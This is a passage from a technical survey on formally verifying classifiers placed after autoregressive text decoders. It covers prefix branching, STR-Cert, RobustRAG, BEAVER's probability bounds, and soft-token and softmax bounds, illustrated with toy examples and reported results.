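where emb_y is the embedding of token y. Since all but one of the δ's are 0, this sum is always the embedding of a real token and never an average.

In the toy decoder, this encoding removes the false alarm. If the variable for "good" is 1, then 2 − z ≥ 1 + z, so z is at most 0.5 and "not" loses by at least 0.1. If the variable for "fine" is 1, then z is at least 0.5 and "not" loses by at least 0.2. The program keeps the link between word and code because both appear in the same constraints.

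Wang and colleagues verify a limit on output length. The solver looks for an input for which some other token scores higher than the end token at each of the first K steps. If no such input exists, the decoder always stops within K steps.

They tested the verifier on a small recurrent network that looks at a picture of one to three handwritten digits and lists them. They wanted to prove that no small change to the pixels could make the list longer than it should be. With 30 minutes per image, the solver found proofs for small changes but often ran out of time on larger ones. An autoregressive decoder could hardly have fewer steps or a smaller vocabulary than this one. A 20-token text with a vocabulary of 150,000 would need three million binary variables for the token choices alone, plus one for every ReLU whose sign is uncertain.

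### Recognising words in photographs

*STR-Cert*, by Shao and colleagues, comes closest of any work so far to bound propagation through a realistic autoregressive text decoder. It certifies networks that read words in photographs, such as those on shop signs. The region to be certified consists of images rather than latent codes, and contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most ε at each pixel. The property is that the network reads the same word in all of them.

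The comparison covers three designs for recognizing text in images. The attention decoder straightens the text, then extracts features with convolutional layers and an LSTM. A second LSTM predicts the word one character at a time. At each step it receives a weighted average of the image features, its previous state and the label it has just predicted. The CTC decoder has similar early stages but predicts a label for each slice of the image without feeding labels back, then merges repeated labels and deletes blanks. ViTSTR is a transformer that predicts all the characters in parallel.

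For each network, the table shows the share of images certified out of the first 200 it read correctly in IIIT5K, a collection of word images from Google searches. Times are averages per image across the experiments.

| Network | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.01 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention decoder (feeds labels back) | 91.0% | 68.0% | 39.0% | not reported | 92 s |
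| CTC decoder (no labels fed back) | 98.5% | 76.5% | 48.5% | not reported | 49 s |
| ViTSTR (parallel) | 97.5% | 75.0% | 57.5% | 24.0% | 14 s |

The gap at ε = 0.005 was wider on IC15, a harder set of photographs taken with wearable cameras, at 11.0% for the attention decoder and 41.0% for ViTSTR.

These gaps cannot be attributed to feedback alone, because the networks differ in much more than the decoder. ViTSTR has about 700,000 parameters, compared with about 500,000 for the other two. It has no straightening stage or LSTM and was trained differently. The CTC decoder is closer to the attention decoder, but it has one LSTM instead of two and slightly different convolutional layers. Small changes in depth can matter just as much. Adding a sixth transformer block to ViTSTR lowered its certified share on IIIT5K at ε = 0.005 from 57.5% to 45.0%, although a version with four blocks did about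 as well as the one with five. An uncertified image may also have a real counterexample, so part of each gap may reflect the networks' robustness rather than the tightness of the bounds.

The results by word length are better evidence, because they compare the same network on short and long words. For both LSTM-based networks, the certified share fell sharply once words had more than nine characters, and the attention decoder was hard to certify on words of 11 or more characters. ViTSTR's share fell less. Longer words are somewhat harder to certify in any network, since one uncertain character can make the proof fail, but ViTSTR doesn't get deeper as the word gets longer.

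Shao and colleagues use the LSTM bounds of Ryou and colleagues, and report that adding more LSTM layers to their networks made certification infeasible. Ryou and colleagues certified a speech classifier with two LSTM layers, so how many layers can be certified seems to depend on the whole pipeline, including the initial image processing.

### Why constant labels avoid the problem

The appendix of *STR-Cert* gives detailed bounds for the LSTM's gates, but Shao and colleagues do not explain how they treat the label that the attention decoder feeds back. The property they certify allows a simple, sound treatment of this label.

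Suppose the network reads "exit" in the original photograph. The verifier first proves that "e" has the highest score at the first step for every image in the region. The second step then always receives the label "e", a constant that needs no bounds. The verifier next proves that the second character is always "x", and continues until it has proved that the end token always comes after "t". It can ignore anything the network predicts after the end token. If the proof fails at any step, the verifier stops and returns "unknown", so it never feeds back a label that might vary.

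The order of the proofs matters. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* notes that a certificate for one token usually assumes a fixed prefix and becomes unsound if an earlier token can change. A proof that the third character is "i" after "ex" does not apply to an image in which the network reads "ax". Certifying the characters from left to right avoids this problem, because each proof relies only on characters that the verifier has already certified.

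With constant labels, there is only one prefix and no impossible pairing of labels with images. The LSTM's state still varies from image to image, and the bounds on it loosen with every character. If *STR-Cert* handles labels this way, its failures on long words come from depth alone, and a decoder whose words vary would also face the other losses.

The method suits text recognition because a slightly altered photograph of a sign should still be read as the same word. A latent region meant to cover paraphrases must decode to different sentences, so the method can help only with the opening words they all share. If every text decoded from the region begins with "The film was", the verifier can feed those three words back as constants and handle a set of possible words only from the fourth word on.

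## Branching over token prefixes

Even when more than one word is possible, a verifier can feed words back to the decoder as constants by treating each possible prefix as a separate case and recording which latent codes can produce it. In the toy decoder, z stays at or below 0.5 after "good" and at or above 0.5 after "fine", which removes the false alarm. The mixed-integer program of Wang and colleagues does the same inside one large problem. Branching splits that problem into many smaller ones, each about a network with a fixed prefix.

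### The procedure

The verifier keeps a list of pairs, each containing a prefix and the region of codes that may produce it. The list starts with the empty prefix paired with the whole latent region Z.

1. Take a pair from the list and bound the decoder's logits over its region. The prefix's embeddings are constants, so only z varies.
2. List the reachable tokens, using bounds on the differences between logits.
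3. For each reachable token i, cut the region down to the codes where i can win, meaning that ℓ_i(z) ≥ ℓ_k(z) for every other reachable token k. Drop i if no codes remain.
4. Append i to the prefix. If i is the end token, or the text has reached the length limit, run the classifier on the finished text. Otherwise put the new pair on the list.
5. Repeat until the list is empty. If every finished text got label c, the property holds.

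The procedure is sound because greedy decoding produces one sequence of tokens for each code in Z, and the code satisfies the winning condition at every step of that sequence, so its text is among those the classifier checked. A code at which two tokens tie belongs to both regions, which adds work but does not affect soundness.

Suppose the toy decoder writes "not" when e + z − 1.3 is positive, instead of e + z − 1.6. This happens for z above 0.3 after "good", where e is 1.0, and for z above 0.9 after "fine", where e is 0.4. The cuts now produce four texts, so the procedure has more to do.

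| Text | Codes that produce it | Share of the region |
|---|---|---|
| good indeed | 0 to 0.3 | 0.3 |
| good not | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 |
| fine indeed | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.4 |
| fine not | 0.9 to 1 | 0.1 |

If the classifier labels the two texts containing "not" as negative, the property fails, and z = 0.4 is a counterexample. Verification also shows that the property holds on exactly 70% of the region.

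### What branching gains and what it costs

The classifier receives only finished texts, so the verifier never has to bound it. The classifier can therefore be a network too large for any verifier, or a program that isn't a network. Branching also avoids the averages of word embeddings that spoiled earlier proofs, and it handles texts of different lengths because each branch ends at its own end token.

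Fixing the prefix also limits how many layers the bounds must pass through in a transformer. The only remaining uncertainty comes from z, so the bounds at each step pass through the decoder's layers once, however long the prefix is. This doesn't hold for an LSTM, because its hidden state still varies with z.

Cuts are easy to use on a line segment, where each is a single number, but harder to use in more dimensions. For example, if a code has two entries between −1 and 1, and a token wins when their sum is at most 0, the token's winning region is a triangle that fills half the square of possible codes. The smallest box containing it is the whole square, so the cut doesn't help a verifier that accepts only boxes. Using the cut requires a verifier that also accepts the inequality as a separate constraint. After 20 steps with three reachable tokens each, a region has 40 such inequalities, two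 per step.

In most decoders the logits are also curved functions of z, so the winning regions have curved edges. The verifier can use a linear upper bound on ℓ_i − ℓ_k and keep every code where that bound is at least 0. The kept set includes every code where token i wins, plus some where it doesn't.

Even with tight bounds, there are at least as many cases as different texts that the decoder writes from Z. A region meant to cover the paraphrases of a review might yield 10,000 texts. The attention decoder of Shao and colleagues needed 92 seconds per word, and at that rate 10,000 texts would take more than ten days, although texts that begin alike would share some of the work. Loose bounds add prefixes that no code in Z produces.

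When the classifier gets a finished text wrong, the verifier can run a few codes from that text's region through the decoder. If one of them produces the text, the text is a real counterexample and the search ends. If none does, the text may be an artefact of loose bounds, and the verifier can split the region and try again. For a property such as "the text never contains this word", the verifier can drop a branch as soon as the word appears, since no continuation can undo the violation. Most classifiers' labels don't allow this, because a later "not" may reverse them. If the list grows past a set limit, the verifier has to return "unknown".

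### Combining labels from slices of an image

No published method appears to run this whole procedure from a latent region of a text generator. Several methods enumerate possible token sequences in related settings, but each fixes something that could vary across a latent region.

*STR-Cert* comes closest in one respect, because it starts from a continuous region, though one made up of images. Its enumeration concerns the CTC decoder, which merges repeated labels and deletes blanks. Several label sequences can therefore give the same word, so the verifier doesn't need to prove that every label stays constant.

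For each slice, the algorithm lists the label predicted on the original image and every other label that the bounds cannot rule out somewhere in the region. If a slice has more than three possible labels, the algorithm stops, because at most three can be harmless (a blank and the labels of the two neighbouring slices). Any other label would add a character to the word or remove one. If every slice has three or fewer, the algorithm checks that every combination still reduces to the original word.

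The combinations matter because changes that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. Suppose the network labels five slices of a sign e, x, x, i, t, which reduces to "exit". Changing only the second slice to "e" still gives "exit", as does changing only the third to "i". Changing both removes the "x" and gives "eit".

The algorithm doesn't record which images cause which label. The second slice might change only in darker images and the third only in lighter ones, so that no image loses the "x". The algorithm would still try the combination, fail, and return "Unsafe", which here means only that the proof didn't succeed. Cutting the region for each label, as in step 3 above, could avoid this failure.

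With T slices, the algorithm may have to try 3^T combinations, but Shao and colleagues found that this rarely matters in practice. The LSTM's bounds loosen along the image, so the number of possible labels usually jumps above three at some slice and the algorithm stops there. Otherwise, only about two dozen combinations remain. The count is small because the property requires one word throughout the region. The algorithm could not stop early in the same way for a region that should produce many sentences.

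### Two branches per step by design

RobustRAG, the system in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, traces several possible outputs to completion. The attacker can put any text into a few of the retrieved passages, so there are infinitely many possible inputs, but the decoding rule allows only a few next tokens.

The language model predicts the next token from each passage separately. RobustRAG adds up each token's probabilities across passages. If the highest total exceeds the second highest by more than a threshold η, RobustRAG writes the leading token. Otherwise it writes the token the model would choose without any passages, which an attacker can influence only through the tokens already written.

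A malicious passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, so k′ malicious passages can change the gap by at most k′. This bound limits which tokens can follow.

| Gap computed from the untouched passages | Tokens that can follow |
|---|---|
| above η + k′ | the leading token |
| above \|η − k′\|, up to η + k′ | the leading token or the no-passage token |
| above 0, up to η − k′ | the no-passage token |
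| anything else | unknown, so certification fails |

The certification algorithm keeps a stack of partial answers. It extends each one with every token that can follow, scores the finished answers, and takes the lowest score as the guarantee.

The threshold largely determines how much the algorithm branches. With one malicious passage and η = 4, it follows only the leading token if the gap is above 5, follows only the no-passage token if the gap is 3 or less, and creates two branches if the gap is in between. With η = 0, the setting for short answers, the second and third rows of the table never apply, so the algorithm either follows a single answer or fails.

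In the main experiment, RobustRAG used ten passages, one of them malicious. With Mistral-7B as the language model, RobustRAG provably gave the correct short answer to 37% of questions in one set and 29% in another. For short biographies, GPT-3.5 scored the answers from 0 to 100. With η = 4, the average guaranteed score was 51.2, compared with 63.4 without an attack. With η = 1, the score without an attack rose to 71.2, but the reported certified score fell to 45.6.

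That 45.6 isn't a true guarantee. Ten steps with two branches each give 1,024 possible answers, and scoring them all with a language model is expensive. When the set was too large, the paper's evaluation took the lowest score from a random 100 answers, so it may have missed the worst one. The figures for η = 4 don't have this problem, although they depend on GPT-3.5 as the judge.

The stack also ignores dependencies between steps. The attacker has to choose the malicious passage once, before the answer begins, but the algorithm lets the attacker choose again at every branching. The guarantee is therefore pessimistic but still sound.

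A text decoder with a latent code z could use a similar fallback. Whenever its top two logits were close, it could write a token that depends on the prefix but not on z. This would limit the branching, but it would also change the decoder and probably reduce the variety of its sentences, and that variety is the reason for using a latent region.

### Giving each branch a probability

When a decoder samples, each branch has a probability rather than a region of inputs where its tokens win. For a single fixed prompt, the verifier can compute this probability exactly by multiplying the token probabilities along the branch.

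BEAVER, by Suresh and colleagues, uses these products to bound the probability that a model's response satisfies a property. It stores the prefixes in a token trie, a tree in which each branch adds one token. The lower bound is the total probability of the finished responses known to satisfy the property. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those known to violate it. At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable unresolved text and, if it is unfinished, runs the model to extend it.

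In BEAVER's worked example, a user asks for a command that lists files. A response violates the property if it contains "rm", "chmod" or the path of the password file. The model starts with "ls" with probability 0.60, "echo" with 0.15, "rm" with 0.12, or one of a few less likely options. BEAVER extends "ls" first and finds two acceptable complete commands with probabilities 0.30 and 0.18, which raise the lower bound to 0.48. An acceptable "echo" command adds 0.10. A complete "rm" command with probability 0.09 lowers the upper bound to 0.91. After eight runs of the model, every unresolved text has probability below the chosen tolerance of 0.08, and BEAVER stops. The true probability of an acceptable response lies between 0.58 and 0.91.

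Checking the property on unfinished texts works better here. Once "rm" or "chmod" appears, every continuation violates the property, so BEAVER can immediately subtract their full probabilities, 0.12 and 0.05, from the upper bound. The bound falls to 0.83 with three fewer runs of the model.

Suresh and colleagues prove that this order of search is the best possible for a given tolerance ε. Any verifier that extends one prefix per run must extend every unfinished prefix whose probability is above ε, and BEAVER extends only those. There are fewer than 1/ε of them at each length, because their probabilities add up to at most 1. BEAVER therefore needs fewer than L/ε runs for responses of up to L tokens, whatever the vocabulary size. For 32 tokens and ε = 0.001, that is fewer than 32,000 runs. But many branches below the tolerance can together leave a lot of probability unresolved, so the final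 interval may still be wide.

The November 2026 version tests five open-weight models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters on three tasks, each with 300 adversarial prompts: leaking email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text. A prompt counts as risky if BEAVER proves that the model violates the property with probability above 10%, and as safe if it proves that the model satisfies the property with probability above 90%. Verifying one prompt for insecure code or toxicity took about two minutes.

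The baseline verifier samples complete responses and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. BEAVER proved 1.2 times as many prompts risky as this baseline on insecure code, and 7.6 times as many on toxicity, where it used less than a quarter of the model runs. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, BEAVER proved 279 prompts risky on toxicity and the baseline proved 34.

Part of BEAVER's advantage on toxicity probably comes from checking prefixes early. It tests every prefix for toxicity and, if the prefix fails, removes all its continuations at once, whereas the sampling verifier removes only one complete response at a time. On email addresses, where BEAVER checks only complete responses, the two verifiers reached similar verdicts, though sampling needed 13 times as many runs.

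The comparison also concerns guarantees with no chance of error. On average, at least 76% of that Llama model's responses to the toxicity prompts were toxic. If 20 of 30 sampled responses are toxic, the true rate is above 10% beyond reasonable doubt, since a rate of 10% or less would produce that result with probability below one in a trillion. If a statistical certificate is acceptable, many of these prompts can therefore be settled with far less computation.

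The guarantees cover sampling at temperature 1, up to the length limit, and require access to the model's token probabilities. BEAVER drops very unlikely tokens to save memory but counts their probability in the upper bound, so the interval remains valid. The results for insecure code also depend on the assumption that a violation found in a prefix persists in every continuation.

### Searching for rare violations

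A lower bound on the probability of a violation can be computed from only some of the violating branches. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal activations to find such branches. The method takes 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt, averages the activations for each set, and uses the difference between the two averages as a direction. It then extends the prefixes whose activations point most strongly in that direction, weighted by their probability.

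This direction is only a heuristic, but a bad one can't make the bound false. Every harmful prefix the search finds has a known probability, and the sum of these probabilities can't exceed the true total. A bad heuristic just finds fewer harmful prefixes. The bound requires that a harmful prefix stays harmful however it continues, and it applies to the temperature and top-k settings used in the search.

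Nazeri and colleagues allowed 1,000 generated tokens per test. In one test with Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 0.8, ordinary sampling found no harmful response, so its 95% confidence interval for the probability of one ran from 0 to 0.049. The tree search proved a lower bound of about 6 in 10 million. With Phi-4 at temperature 1, the proven lower bound was around 2 in 100 trillion and the statistical upper bound was 0.264.

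Such a small lower bound proves that a violation is possible and supplies an example, but it gives little information about how often violations happen. In most of the tests, any response containing a word from a short list counted as harmful, so the bound would include a refusal that mentioned one of the words. Suresh and colleagues built a faster version of the method and ran it with BEAVER's budget. It proved fewer prompts risky than BEAVER did, and it could not prove any prompt safe because it gives no upper bound on violations.

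### Repeating the search over a list of inputs

The same kind of tree can cover a finite set of inputs. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) applies this idea to a small transformer that plans how to manufacture a part. Each input describes the part using six features, each with a few possible values, which gives 7,840 different inputs. The output is a sequence of operations such as milling and drilling.

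For each input, their method builds a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for every move between them. The states are prefixes. The method drops tokens with probability below 0.5%, along with branches whose total probability falls below 0.0001, and records how much probability it has dropped. For a property of complete plans, this gives

P_kept ≤ P_true ≤ P_kept + P_dropped,

where P_kept is the probability of the acceptable plans still in the tree. If the interval is too wide, the method goes back to the dropped branches with the most probability and extends them.

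The lower bounds then give a minimum number of inputs for which the model satisfies the property with at least a given probability. But if the property is itself a violation, such as a plan with its operations in the wrong order, a lower bound of zero doesn't prove that violations never occur.

The size of the tree also depends heavily on the model. A version trained on 1% of the parts needed an average of 934 states per input, while one trained on 10% needed 16 because it was nearly certain of each token. Even a version with perfect test accuracy assigned more than 9% of its probability to plans that greedy decoding never selects.

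*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, checks generation restricted to the most probable tokens at each step. Its results therefore apply to the full model only if one also accounts for the excluded tokens.

### From fixed inputs to a latent region

A latent region contains infinitely many codes, so they cannot be listed one by one. The table compares what each method allows to vary.

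| Method | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| CTC algorithm of Shao and colleagues | every pixel, within ε | the word that the network must read |
| RobustRAG | the malicious passages | the question and the other passages |
| BEAVER | the random draws | the prompt |
| Tree search of Nazeri and colleagues | the random draws | the prompt |
| Markov chains of Spieker and colleagues | the random draws and an input from a finite list | the list |

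BEAVER's search order would still suit a latent region under greedy decoding. Each prefix has a weight, which is the share of codes that produce it under the distribution μ. In the modified toy decoder, the four texts have weights 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. These weights add up to 1, like BEAVER's probabilities, so fewer than L/ε unfinished prefixes can have a weight above ε. To prove a property for 95% of the region, a verifier could extend the heaviest prefixes first and leave the rest unresolved.

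The weights are much harder to obtain than token probabilities, which the model computes in a single run. On a segment they are lengths, but in dozens of dimensions they are volumes of regions with many faces. The regions may also overlap, because loose bounds can assign the same code to several prefixes. A safe lower bound on the certified share is

1 − total weight of the regions for wrong or unresolved texts.

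Overlaps and overestimated volumes only lower this bound, so it stays valid. But if the overestimates are large, as with the box around the triangle, the bound soon falls to zero.

One could instead draw codes at random and treat each as a fixed prompt. Suresh and colleagues similarly draw 300 prompts from a large collection and run BEAVER on each. From the counts they conclude, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the collection's prompts about email addresses are risky for each of the five models. The verdict on each sampled prompt is exact, and the confidence level applies only to generalizing from the sample to the collection.

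## Replacing discrete tokens with continuous or parallel outputs

Branching over prefixes leaves the decoder unchanged but multiplies the verifier's work. Another option is to change the decoder so that it outputs vectors instead of chosen tokens, or chooses all its tokens at once. Either change makes the bounds easier to compute. But the new decoder still has to round to tokens somewhere to produce readable text, and a proof that leaves out the rounding doesn't cover that text.

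### Soft tokens

A soft token is an average of the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

e_soft = Σ_i p_i · emb_i.

The decoder feeds this vector back in place of a single token's embedding. Softmax is continuous, so e_soft is too, and the decoding loop unrolls into a series of continuous layers. Some language models already use soft tokens to reason in vectors before they answer. *Soft Token Alignment for Cross-Lingual Reasoning* (2026) notes that such a vector "corresponds to no single discrete token", so a certificate that is true for soft tokens can be false for words.

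Take the toy decoder with only "good" and "fine" in its vocabulary. The probability p of "good" falls from 0.731 at z = 0 to 0.269 at z = 1, so the soft embedding, 0.4 + 0.6p, falls from 0.839 to 0.561. Suppose the classifier accepts an embedding e when

0.2 − |e − 0.7| > 0.

On [0.561, 0.839] this score is at least 0.061, so the property holds for every z, and plain intervals are enough to prove it. But the real words have embeddings 1.0 and 0.4, both 0.3 away from 0.7, so both score −0.1. The classifier therefore rejects everything the real decoder can write, even though the proof is correct.

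The soft property can also fail when the real one holds. The classifier |e − 0.7| − 0.1 from an earlier example accepts both words but rejects the soft embedding at z = 0.5, which equals 0.7.

Soft tokens also change the words that follow. The modified toy decoder writes "not" as its second word when e + z − 1.3 is positive. With discrete tokens, this happens for z between 0.3 and 0.5 and again above 0.9. With the soft embedding as e, it happens whenever z is above about 0.64. The two versions produce different second words on 46% of the region.

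Dividing the logits by a small temperature brings the soft embedding closer to the leading token's embedding. At temperature 0.1, the soft embedding at z = 0 is 0.99997, which the first classifier rejects, so the false certificate disappears. But the soft embedding at z = 0.5 is still 0.7, because a continuous function that goes from 1.0 to 0.4 must pass through the values in between. If a word never leads by much, the soft embedding may never come close to that word's embedding.

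Large models often treat a soft token much like its leading token. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly a million reasoning steps of a 32-billion-parameter model. The model's predictions after a soft token were almost the same as after the leading token alone, and often completely different from those after the second most likely token. These results describe typical steps, but a certificate concerns the worst code in the region. Under greedy decoding, any connected region that produces more than one text contains codes where two tokens tie.

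A soft token also doesn't give the average of what the model would predict after each real token. Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, using controlled prompts, four models and their own version of soft tokens. In all four models, the predictions were closer to an average of log-probabilities than to an average of probabilities. Averaging log-probabilities makes a word unlikely overall if it is nearly impossible after one candidate token. A soft certificate therefore can't be read as a statement about average text either.

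Existing soft-token systems aren't fully continuous. Wu, Lu and colleagues average over at most the 30 most probable tokens, so the vector can jump when the 30th and 31st swap places. The soft phase ends when a special end-of-thinking token becomes the most probable, and the model then writes its answer in ordinary tokens. The basic soft method was also less accurate than ordinary sampling, by 2.3 to 6.4 points on the three models tested, averaged over eight benchmarks. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) reports the best results from training with soft tokens and then running the model with discrete ones. A certificate for the soft version wouldn't cover a model run this way.

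### Gumbel-softmax and straight-through training

Soft tokens can also imitate sampling. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, add Gumbel noise g_i to each log-probability and apply a softmax with temperature τ:

y_i = exp((ln p_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_k exp((ln p_k + g_k)/τ).

For fixed noise, the weights y_i are continuous in the logits, but the counterexample still holds. The first random seed from the earlier example adds 0.1 to "good" and 0.5 to "fine". At τ = 1, the soft embedding then lies in [0.519, 0.787], and the first classifier accepts that whole interval with a score of at least 0.019. With the same noise, the real decoder writes "good" or "fine", and the classifier rejects both. Jang and colleagues note that their samples differ from true categorical samples at any temperature above zero, and they round them to discrete choices when evaluating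 a model.

The straight-through method looks similar but does not make verification easier. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) describes it as making a hard choice when the network runs and treating that step as smooth only in the training gradients. A verifier bounds the network as it runs, so it must still handle the discontinuity.

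### A sound version

The verifier can cover real text by replacing the soft embedding at every step with the convex hull of the reachable tokens' embeddings. This hull contains the embedding of each reachable token and every weighted average of them, so it includes both the real tokens and the soft ones.

In the example, the hull is [0.4, 1.0]. The first classifier's lowest score there is −0.1, so the verifier correctly does not certify it. Using the hull introduces the looseness described earlier, though certified training for word substitutions can make a classifier more reliable on the averages inside the hull.

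### Bounding the softmax function

Verifiers still need good bounds on softmax. Every attention layer contains one, and so does any claim about a token's probability. The simplest bound uses differences between logits. If d_j is the smallest value that ℓ_j − ℓ_1 can take on the region, then

p_1 ≤ 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠1} exp(d_j)).

In the three-word toy decoder, the logit of "good" is always at least 0.5 higher than that of "bad", and the logit of "fine" is at least 1 higher. The formula therefore gives an upper bound of 0.186 on the probability of "bad", compared with 0.233 from separate logit ranges. The true maximum is 0.140.

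Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, derive bounds that vary with the logits instead of staying constant. Let each logit ℓ_j lie between L_j and U_j, and let c_j be the straight line joining the two ends of the curve exp(ℓ_j) over that range. The curve lies below the line, so replacing each term of the denominator by c_j can only make the fraction smaller:

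p_1 ≥ exp(ℓ_1) / Σ_j c_j(ℓ_j).

For the upper bound, they write p_1 as exp(r), where r = ℓ_1 − ln Σ_j exp(ℓ_j), and again replace the exponential by a straight line. If p_1 lies between p_lo and p_hi, then

p_1 ≤ p_lo + (p_hi − p_lo) · (r − ln p_lo) / (ln p_hi − ln p_lo).

In the two-word decoder at z = 0.5, the true probability of "good" is 0.5, and these formulas bound it between 0.443 and 0.556. The older linear bounds that Wei and colleagues compare against are 0.353 and 0.731. Verifiers such as CROWN need linear bounds, so Wei and colleagues provide planes that touch the new bounds at the middle of the range.

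The effect depended heavily on the network. For a medium-sized attention network that classifies handwritten digits, the best of the new bounds raised the certified share from 30.0% to 71.6% when each pixel could change by 5/256. For a transformer that classifies film reviews, the certified share rose only from 26.4% to 28.2% under the largest change to the word embeddings, and did not improve under the smallest. Other steps in the text network were probably losing more precision than the softmax.

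STR-Cert's sum-to-one constraint gives a new range for a single probability p_k. If l_i and u_i are the bounds on the other probabilities, then

1 − Σ_{i≠k} u_i ≤ p_k ≤ 1 − Σ_{i≠k} l_i.

The width of this new range is the sum of the other ranges' widths, so Shao and colleagues apply the constraint to the probability with the loosest bounds.

In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) compute the exact minimum of a weighted sum Σ_i c_i p_i of softmax outputs p_i, with fixed coefficients c_i, when only a separate range for each logit is known. They prove that every logit is at one end of its range at the minimum. If the tokens are sorted by c_i, those with the smallest coefficients take their highest logits and the rest take their lowest. The verifier only has to find where to switch, so 150,000 tokens give 150,001 candidates. On small attention networks that tell the digit 0 from 1,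 using the exact minimum raised the certified share from 20.3% to 77.8% in one setting. With all ten digits and the same perturbation, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi apply the result to attention, but it also applies to a soft token's embedding, which is a weighted sum of probabilities with the tokens' embeddings as the coefficients. The table shows each method's result for the toy decoder with all three words, starting from the separate logit ranges.

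| Method | Range of the soft embedding |
|---|---|
| Each probability bounded separately | [0.091, 0.868] |
| The same, with the probabilities adding up to 1 | [0.213, 0.710] |
| Exact minimum and maximum over the logit ranges | [0.304, 0.673] |
| True range | [0.342, 0.673] |

None of these ranges contains 1.0, the embedding of "good", although greedy decoding outputs "good" on half the region. Tighter softmax bounds don't help, because they only describe the average more precisely, and a certificate for text has to cover the words themselves.

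### Choosing every token at once

A parallel decoder computes the logits for all positions in one pass, then takes an argmax at each position. No token becomes an input to a later step, so a longer text does not add layers. This is consistent with the smaller drop on long words for STR-Cert's parallel network.

With three reachable tokens at each of 20 positions, there are still 3²⁰ combinations. The verifier can check each one, or it can give the classifier the convex hull of the reachable embeddings at each position. The second option takes one pass but again includes averages of those embeddings.

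Parallel decoding can also produce worse text. Kawamura and colleagues use a prompt with two acceptable answers, "Harry Potter" and "Star Wars". If the two are equally likely and the decoder draws each word independently, half its answers will be "Harry Wars" or "Star Potter". More accurate probabilities at each position would not fix this, because the decoder would still draw each word without taking the other into account.

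A verifier can lose the same link between words even when the decoder keeps it. Suppose greedy decoding writes "Harry Potter" for z below 0.5 and "Star Wars" above it. A verifier that treats the two positions separately must also check "Harry Wars" and "Star Potter", which the decoder never writes. Cutting the range of z at 0.5 removes these false combinations, just as a well-placed cut removed the earlier false alarm.

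Masked diffusion language models are only partly parallel. They start with a mask token at every position, predict all the words at once, keep those with the highest confidence and run again with the rest still masked. Kept tokens therefore become inputs to the next pass, and the ranking by confidence is another discrete choice. In the soft-token versions, an undecided position receives

(1 − λ) · emb_mask + λ · Σ_i p_i · emb_i,

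where λ is between 0 and 1 and the sum runs over the k most probable tokens. This keeps more information between passes, but the model still commits to discrete tokens as it goes. Kawamura and colleagues follow an arc between the mask and the average instead of a straight line, which suits models not trained on soft tokens but gives a verifier sines and divisions to bound.

No one appears to have verified a text classifier through a decoder with continuous or parallel outputs. STR-Cert proves that a parallel text-recognition network keeps outputting the same word, but no second network classifies that word.

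### Text autoencoders

The latent region in the film-review example would come from a text autoencoder. Samuel Bowman and colleagues trained an early one in 2015, with recurrent networks as both encoder and decoder. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) describes a more recent one, Optimus, which joins two pretrained transformers, BERT as the encoder and GPT-2 as the decoder. GPT-2 can write a sentence from just the latent code and a start token. The first token's logits depend continuously on the code, but the decoder then rounds them to a discrete token, and it rounds again for every token that follows.

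T5VQVAE, another model in Zhang's thesis, rounds even earlier, replacing each encoder vector with an entry from a learned codebook before decoding. Its codes therefore come from a finite set, and a ball around one of them contains only codes made from codebook entries.

*SONAR* (2023) presents a larger multilingual autoencoder. Its text encoder has 24 layers and averages its outputs over the sentence into a single 1,024-entry vector, according to *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* (2024). Its decoder began as part of a translation model and writes one token at a time. Even without the token choices, the decoder would be hard to bound. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes transformer verification as still at a very early stage. Its experiments cover only encoders used as classifiers,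 including TinyBERT, a compressed language model, whereas SONAR has about a billion parameters.

Researchers have used these latent spaces to search for failures. In *SPARTA*, Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) test systems that mark the part of an image a question refers to. They encode the question with SONAR, draw codes from a normal distribution around its code and decode them into candidate paraphrases. Reinforcement learning then shifts the distribution towards questions that make the system mark the wrong area, with a penalty for moving too far from the original code. *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (2024) similarly searches the latent space of a text autoencoder for sentences that fool classifiers.

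These searches run the whole decoder, including every token choice, so any failure they find is a real decoder output. However, they can't certify a region. No published work appears to prove a classifier correct on every sentence a text autoencoder decodes from a latent region.

### Language models that predict vectors

Some newer language models postpone the choice of tokens. *SONAR-LLM* (2025) predicts the SONAR vector of the next sentence from the vectors of the sentences so far, and SONAR's decoder then turns that vector into words. The prediction is continuous, but the decoder still rounds to discrete tokens when it produces the sentence. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026), which extends SONAR to more languages, also notes that such models need a decoder to produce readable text.

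A verifier could bound the predicted vector and pass the bounds directly to a classifier that takes sentence vectors as input. This creates the same gap as leaving out an image decoder, because the classifier normally receives a vector encoded from the finished sentence rather than the predicted one.

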